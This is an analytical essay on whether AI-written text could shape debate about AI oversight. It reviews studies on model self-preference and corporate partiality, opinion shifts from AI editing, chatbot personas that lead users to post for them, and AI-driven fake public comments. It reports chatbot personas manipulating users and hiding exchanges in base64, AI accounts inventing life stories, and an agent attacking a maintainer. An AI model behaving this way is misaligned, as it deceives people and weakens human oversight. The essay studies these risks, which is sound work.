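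| EA Forum before 3 July 2026 | Probably no disclosure needed | Disclosure at the top |
| EA Forum since 3 July 2026 | Probably no label | Probably a label saying "Partly" or "Mostly AI-written" |

Under the 2025 rules, it isn't clear whether the 20 minutes of dictation counted towards the 30. If it did, she spent enough time.

Although the experiment and conclusions are hers in both versions, LessWrong still requires a block for the heavy rewrite because the LLM may have added reasons or degrees of confidence that she never expressed. If she leaves out the block, software checks the post first, and a high score stops it from appearing. The EA Forum recommends using an LLM to turn a spoken "mind-dump" into an essay, provided the result is good. It would publish either version, but a poor one might not stay on the front page.

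She could also give the LLM samples of her earlier posts, as Nanda does. The result would sound more like her and would probably get a lower score, even if the LLM had rewritten just as many sentences, so a low score doesn't show that she chose the words. On either site she can add a short note saying that she dictated the draft and describing what the LLM changed, which readers can't learn from a detector.

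## Could AI systems shape the debate about their own oversight?

AI systems could shape the debate about their own oversight, and probably already do in small ways. Oversight here means people's ability to test, restrict, correct and switch off AI. But nobody seems to have shown that AI-written text has changed anyone's view of a rule for AI. The evidence comes from related subjects, such as how models rate careers in AI or edit posts about gun control.

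AI text can influence the debate in four ways:

- People let an LLM write or edit for them, and the model's leanings enter their text.
- A chatbot takes on a persona that leads its user to post on its behalf.
- A company or campaign uses AI to simulate public support.
- A model pursues an aim of its own.

A post arguing against stricter testing of AI models could come about in any of these ways and read exactly the same.

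### Do models favour AI?

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 LLMs in three experiments. The first used 100 differently worded questions asking for the top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. Nobody knows how often it should appear, so this alone doesn't show bias. The questions also asked for the best options at the moment, a wording that seems to make LLMs recommend AI more often.

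The other two experiments compared the models' estimates with official US records. The models estimated the pay for 2,004 jobs, half of them AI jobs and half non-AI jobs matched by occupation, state and industry. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to the AI one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more according to the records. The models also estimated how many degrees and other credentials college programmes had awarded, and overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates favoured AI in both experiments.

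Favouritism may not explain all of this. The pay records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate that employers can exceed. If employers do so more often for AI specialists, the models' estimates are more accurate than they look. The gap for college programmes also fell to 15% among programmes with a figure for the previous year, so part of the gap may come from the models guessing too high for new programmes.

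Even real enthusiasm for AI careers wouldn't show a model's position on regulation, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy may want stricter rules for that reason.

### Do models favour themselves and their makers?

Self-preference would matter more for oversight, because rules often affect particular models and companies. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports five studies with about 20,000 queries. In the basic task, a model was given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and had to put one of them next to each word in a list of good and bad words. In their public chat interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words with their own name and bad words with the rival's between 87% and 98% of the time.

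The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the connection that programmers use, without the usual opening instruction that it was ChatGPT. It came back when they added that instruction, and when they told the model that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured that model instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that one of its preferences faded without reversing. The assigned identity also changed which company the models favoured and, less consistently, which chief executive. Lehr and colleagues also report self-preference in evaluations of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

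These percentages probably overstate the strength of the preference, because the task forces a choice on every word, so even a slight preference can produce a very one-sided result. The preference also depends on a sentence in the prompt, which makes it look more like part of a role than a fixed loyalty. A forum that offers its own AI editing tool might therefore reduce the preference by not telling the model which model it is.

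Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, studied something closer to public debate. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether the author was fair or whether to cancel a subscription. Other LLMs graded how favourable each answer was to the company, on a scale from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable models were to their own company, after allowing for differences between models, stories, questions and graders.

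On the partiality scale, 0 is impartial. A score of 1 would mean the models were always entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

| Company | Partiality | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
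| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The xAI figure corresponds to about 0.6 points on the graders' scale and the OpenAI figure to about 0.14. A user probably wouldn't notice the smaller effects in a single conversation. The graders didn't know which company had made the model they were grading, and a separate check found no sign that they favoured their own makers.

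The newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect. Models may be becoming less partial, or the newer ones may be better at recognising a test. Only two models, both recent versions of Claude, sometimes reminded the user that Anthropic had made them and that their answer deserved some scepticism.

### Has anyone tested views on AI rules?

Very few studies have tested models' views on AI rules directly. Two of Finke and Casper's 25 questions were about regulation. One asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and the other asked how regulators should respond. They don't report separate results for these two, but they do print DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer that OpenAI's allegation of improper data collection was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data. They picked this answer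 because it was unusually favourable, so it doesn't show how often models answer this way.

In *Assessing the Impact of the European AI Act on Innovation Dynamics*, Nizza asked Llama, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the EU's main AI law. Their answers differed, and those from Llama and ChatGPT expressed concern that the law would stifle innovation. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey by Bojic and colleagues in which LLMs were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

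The opinion a model gives when asked directly does not reliably predict how it will change other people's writing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favorable.

### What editing does to an opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine LLMs improve social media posts, or draft posts from one-sentence arguments, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B made the posts it improved more favourable on every topic except atheism.

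AI wasn't one of the 13 topics, and it is hard to guess which way a shift would go. A model that makes posts more favourable to whatever they discuss could strengthen a call for AI regulation as easily as a defence of AI companies.

The same researchers used a mathematical model to work out how small shifts could spread through a network. Each person *i* starts with an opinion *x*ᵢ(0) and updates it at each step by the rule

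*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

Here λᵢ is the weight person *i* gives to their starting opinion, *W*ᵢⱼ is how much person *j* influences them, and *f* describes how the AI changes an opinion before it reaches other people. In the simplest case, *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, so the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this to an invisible neighbour with a fixed opinion who influences everyone.

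Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, ν is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9. A single edit changes a post from 0.50 to 0.53. If people give their starting opinion a weight of only 10%, opinions settle at about 0.64, nearly five times the shift from one edit. If they give it a weight of 50%, opinions settle at about 0.53, so the network adds nothing to the effect of a single edit. Researchers with settled views on AI risk are probably closer to the second case, and newcomers who learn the subject from a forum may be closer to the first.

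### Measured effects on readers and writers

The best measurements of how AI writing affects readers' impressions come from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. An LLM then wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's rating, notes or own text. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI thought its versions came from people with more extreme and more confident views.

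In a later experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points further than human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant when it had changed this only a little. Readers in a trust game also gave writers of AI-assisted paragraphs about 1.6p more out of 20p.

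The AI made these paragraphs more persuasive whichever side they argued for, so its effects should roughly cancel out if both sides of a debate use it equally. If 60% of the AI-assisted paragraphs argued for one side, the average net push toward that side would be only about 0.28 points per paragraph. Unequal use of AI could still affect a debate, even if the models had no leanings of their own.

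AI writing tools can also change the views of the people who use them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contested subjects with or without an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased. The subjects included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who used the tool later expressed opinions closer to its position, and most hadn't noticed its bias. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found a similar effect on subject matter. In 1,291 writing sessions, the topics that a positive or critical assistant suggested carried over, imperfectly, into people's final texts.

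Forums that accept AI-assisted text if the author vouches for it have a problem, since an author may sincerely agree with an argument because the tool suggested it. Comparing the post with notes the author wrote before using the tool would show much more about the tool's influence than asking whether the author agrees with the post.

The companies that make these tools have little commercial reason to stop them from exaggerating writers' political positions. Röttger and colleagues roughly halved the exaggeration by generating several versions and choosing the one closest to the writer's own position, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

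### Personas that lead users to post for them

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting long texts online on behalf of an AI character they believed they had awakened. Adele Lopez investigated them for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and used no AI in case it interfered with the results.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in early April. Most involved GPT-4o. A typical case developed over several months:

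1. A user reported that their chatbot had awakened or that an entity had emerged.
2. The user introduced the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that it had written. Their other interests largely disappeared from the account.
3. The user and the persona started a project. Some spread prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and some published texts partly meant to enter the training data of future models.
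4. In some cases, almost everything the account posted came to be AI-written, including long exchanges with other personas.

Many of these projects campaigned for AI rights. Lopez is more comfortable with this advocacy than with anything else the personas did, because she considers it mostly open and honest, and a legitimate way for an unhappy group to improve its situation. It also usually matches something the user already values. But it bears on oversight, because a right to continue existing, for example, would limit a developer's freedom to retire a model.

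When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return and the company restored it within days. This is the clearest sign that users' attachment to a chatbot can affect a company's decisions about it. Many people may simply have liked GPT-4o, so this isn't evidence that personas organised the campaign.

Lopez selected accounts that fit a pattern and gives no count of them, so her work shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Moderators of ordinary Reddit communities usually removed the posts quickly, and LessWrong's moderators reject most AI-written posts by newcomers. The personas have therefore probably had little direct influence on research forums.

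### Are the users acting on their own beliefs?

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that "parasitic" is the wrong word for what may be misguided kindness, since people who believe a sentient being needs help would naturally post odd texts for it. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that says the Bible infects its readers but never mentions that Christians believe it.

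Lopez agrees that most of the users act out of altruism and curiosity. But she thinks the chatbots also gave them an inflated sense of their own importance, and that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person consents to it. I think the objection is right about the users' motives, but their sincerity doesn't show how much the AI influenced them, and much of what they believed about the persona came from the persona itself.

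In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas takes the comparison with biology further. He argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and behaviour, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that survives because it makes people post, so the persona's good intentions don't guarantee that the pattern is harmless. Douglas doesn't think this justifies ignoring all of a persona's arguments, since a claim can help a pattern spread and still be true.

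His account makes testable predictions. If selection is strong, personas should have split into distinct types by late 2026, each suited to one way of spreading. Those that spread through public posting should harm their users more than those that depend on a long private relationship. AI-rights advocacy should last longer than decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test yet, so the biology remains a useful source of hypotheses but not an established explanation.

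### Simulated public support

Campaigners have already used AI to write to regulators. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against rules encouraging a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The regulator had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

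Using AI to draft a letter that a resident reads and approves isn't very different from offering a form letter, but sending it without the resident's knowledge is fraud. The important question is therefore whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Planning Magazine later said only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, but nobody can tell whether the comments decided it.

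People can flood a public consultation with fake comments without using an LLM. When the US communications regulator consulted on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, it received more than 22 million comments. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023), over 8.5 million came from a campaign led by broadband companies, many of them in the names of people who hadn't agreed. A student used software to submit another 7 million on the opposite side. LLMs make it easy to word every comment differently, so officials can no longer find a campaign just by looking for identical comments.

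Experts told Nextgov/FCW that agencies don't simply count comments, which limits the effect of a flood of near-empty messages. But an LLM can also write detailed objections that officials have to read and answer.

None of these cases concerns AI rules. Techdirt's *The Patent Troll Lobby Set Up An AI-Powered Comment Creator* describes the closest one, in which a patent lobby group offered a tool for writing comments on patent policy. Consultations on AI are open to the same tactics, and the companies they affect have an interest in the outcome, but that isn't evidence that any of those companies has used them.

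Some AI-written submissions express real people's views. Global Research, a firm that analyses consultation responses, reports in *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025) that more and more people use ChatGPT to organise their ideas and write their submissions. Some might not have responded without it.

AI companies can also influence debate through the tools that other people use to read and write, which most campaigners don't control. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that has Grok explain posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions. There is no evidence that X intended the effect. But a company could use a single guideline like this to influence a debate about AI rules without anyone submitting a fake comment.

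### A model with an aim of its own

There seems to be no documented case of a model posting in a research forum to pursue an aim of its own. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a competent attempt would look like an ordinary post.

The closest cases have possible explanations other than an AI system's self-interest. Finke and Casper suggest that a model might protect its maker's reputation because this helps the model, or that companies may have trained their models to do so, deliberately or by accident. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had instructions not to back down, and its operator could have prompted the attack.

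Lopez considers whether some personas are deliberately preparing for a takeover. In one exchange, two of them switched to base64, an encoding that software can read easily but most people can't. She decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence and preserving life. She thinks deliberate malice is less likely than a pattern that spreads without anyone planning it. The encoded messages show that the personas could hide a conversation from their users, but a chatbot playing a secretive character might do the same.

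Investigators would need different evidence to establish each explanation:

| Explanation for a post | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The model's leanings entered through writing help | The argument is missing from the author's notes, and the same model adds it to other people's drafts |
| A persona led the user to post | The chat history shows the persona proposing the post or asking for it |
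| A campaign organised it | Contracts, payments, or many accounts under one operator |
| The model pursued its own aim | Complete logs contain no instruction to take this position, and the model keeps pursuing it under different operators and finds new methods when one fails |

Researchers could also run an experiment in which a model edits the same essay about safety inspections three times, after being told that the rules will apply to itself, to a rival model or to aircraft. A general dislike of regulation should affect all three versions. If the model is showing self-preference, it should favor whichever system the researchers told it it was. It would be more plausible that the model had an aim of its own if it weakened only the rules that applied to it, and did so more when it had reason to think nobody would check. Even then, the researchers would have to rule out that it was imitating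 stories about AI systems that resist control.

### Does hidden influence weaken oversight?

The central argument for worrying about all this has five steps:

1. People decide how to test, restrict and correct AI systems.
2. They form their judgement partly in journals, conferences, forums and public consultations.
3. AI systems write a substantial and often unlabelled share of the text there.
4. Some of that text is biased in favour of AI systems or repeats the same mistakes.
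5. The people who oversee AI therefore depend, without knowing it, on the judgement of the systems they oversee.

The first three steps are largely sound, although regulators and companies also rely on test results, incident reports and the law. The fourth step is the weakest because no study has shown that LLMs push human writing towards supporting less oversight, and they could have the opposite effect.

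The evidence for shared mistakes is better. AI reviewers of the same paper tend to raise the same points, and when their errors are correlated, several reviews provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose most LLMs overrate a method for detecting deception in AI systems because early papers praised it. AI-written conference reviews, forum comments and consultation responses could all repeat that judgement, and a regulator would see broad agreement. This would weaken oversight even if no model was biased towards itself and nobody intended to deceive.

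The argument is also stronger for some texts than for others, such as a paper reporting that a company's newest model evades monitoring. If a reviewer asked that same model to assess the paper, the editor would not see the conflict of interest, which a human reviewer from the company would have to declare. The partiality that Finke and Casper measured is small for most companies, but it could matter for a borderline paper. They suggest that researchers use models from more than one company, or no models at all, for politically sensitive work. This would reduce bias toward a single company, but not mistakes that models from different companies share.

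### Do good arguments survive scrutiny?

One reply is that it doesn't matter who wrote an argument, because a bad one will fail when people examine it and a good one deserves to succeed. This reply works well for claims that readers can check. For example, if an LLM finds an error in a safety evaluation, anyone with the data can confirm it.

Much of the debate about oversight is harder to check. People's views on whether a company deserves trust, or how much delay a safety test is worth, depend on judgement and on which considerations they have heard. Accurate arguments can still mislead them if most of the arguments for one side are missing. The people checking these arguments may also be using the same LLMs, which would make them less likely to notice what those models leave out.

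The success of the undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview doesn't refute this reply, because some of their arguments may have been good. But scrutinizing arguments gives little protection against false testimony, such as the life stories some of the accounts invented.

### What AI systems may know about themselves

Another reply is that excluding AI systems could lose useful information. A model might be able to report that an evaluation is easy to cheat, or that its developer is hiding something. LessWrong allows for this possibility by making an exception for AI agents with important information that isn't widely known.

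Self-reports from current models need checking. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash about their identity through the API, both identified themselves as Claude 2.0. A model that picks up a false name from the wording of a question may pick up false motives in the same way. Self-reports are most useful when they lead to something people can confirm, such as a reproducible flaw in a test.

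This is also a reason for AI systems to take part openly. Readers can use a model's information about itself only if they know that a model is contributing, and which one. An unlabelled post hides the model's possible expertise and conflict of interest.

### Would open participation be enough?

AI systems that participate openly don't deceive readers about what they are. Lopez's view of AI-rights advocacy shows that people can accept open participation even when they distrust much else that chatbots do. Labelling an AI system's argument about shutdown rules lets readers consider its source. If the label also names the model and a responsible person, readers can ask for the instructions behind the argument.

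Labelling AI-written comments doesn't limit their number, and a thousand labelled comments may all repeat one view generated by a single model. A consultation could group them by model and treat each group as one contribution, but this would be unfair to people who used AI only to put their own views into words.

Labels also can't correct a leaning that the author has adopted from an LLM. Someone may ask an LLM to improve a paragraph on AI regulation, come to agree with the stronger version, and then disclose exactly which tool they used. Readers still wouldn't know what the author thought before using it. For especially important contributions, such as reviews of safety research, the most practical safeguard is to have reviewers write down their own assessment before they use an LLM, a requirement that the next ICLR is introducing.
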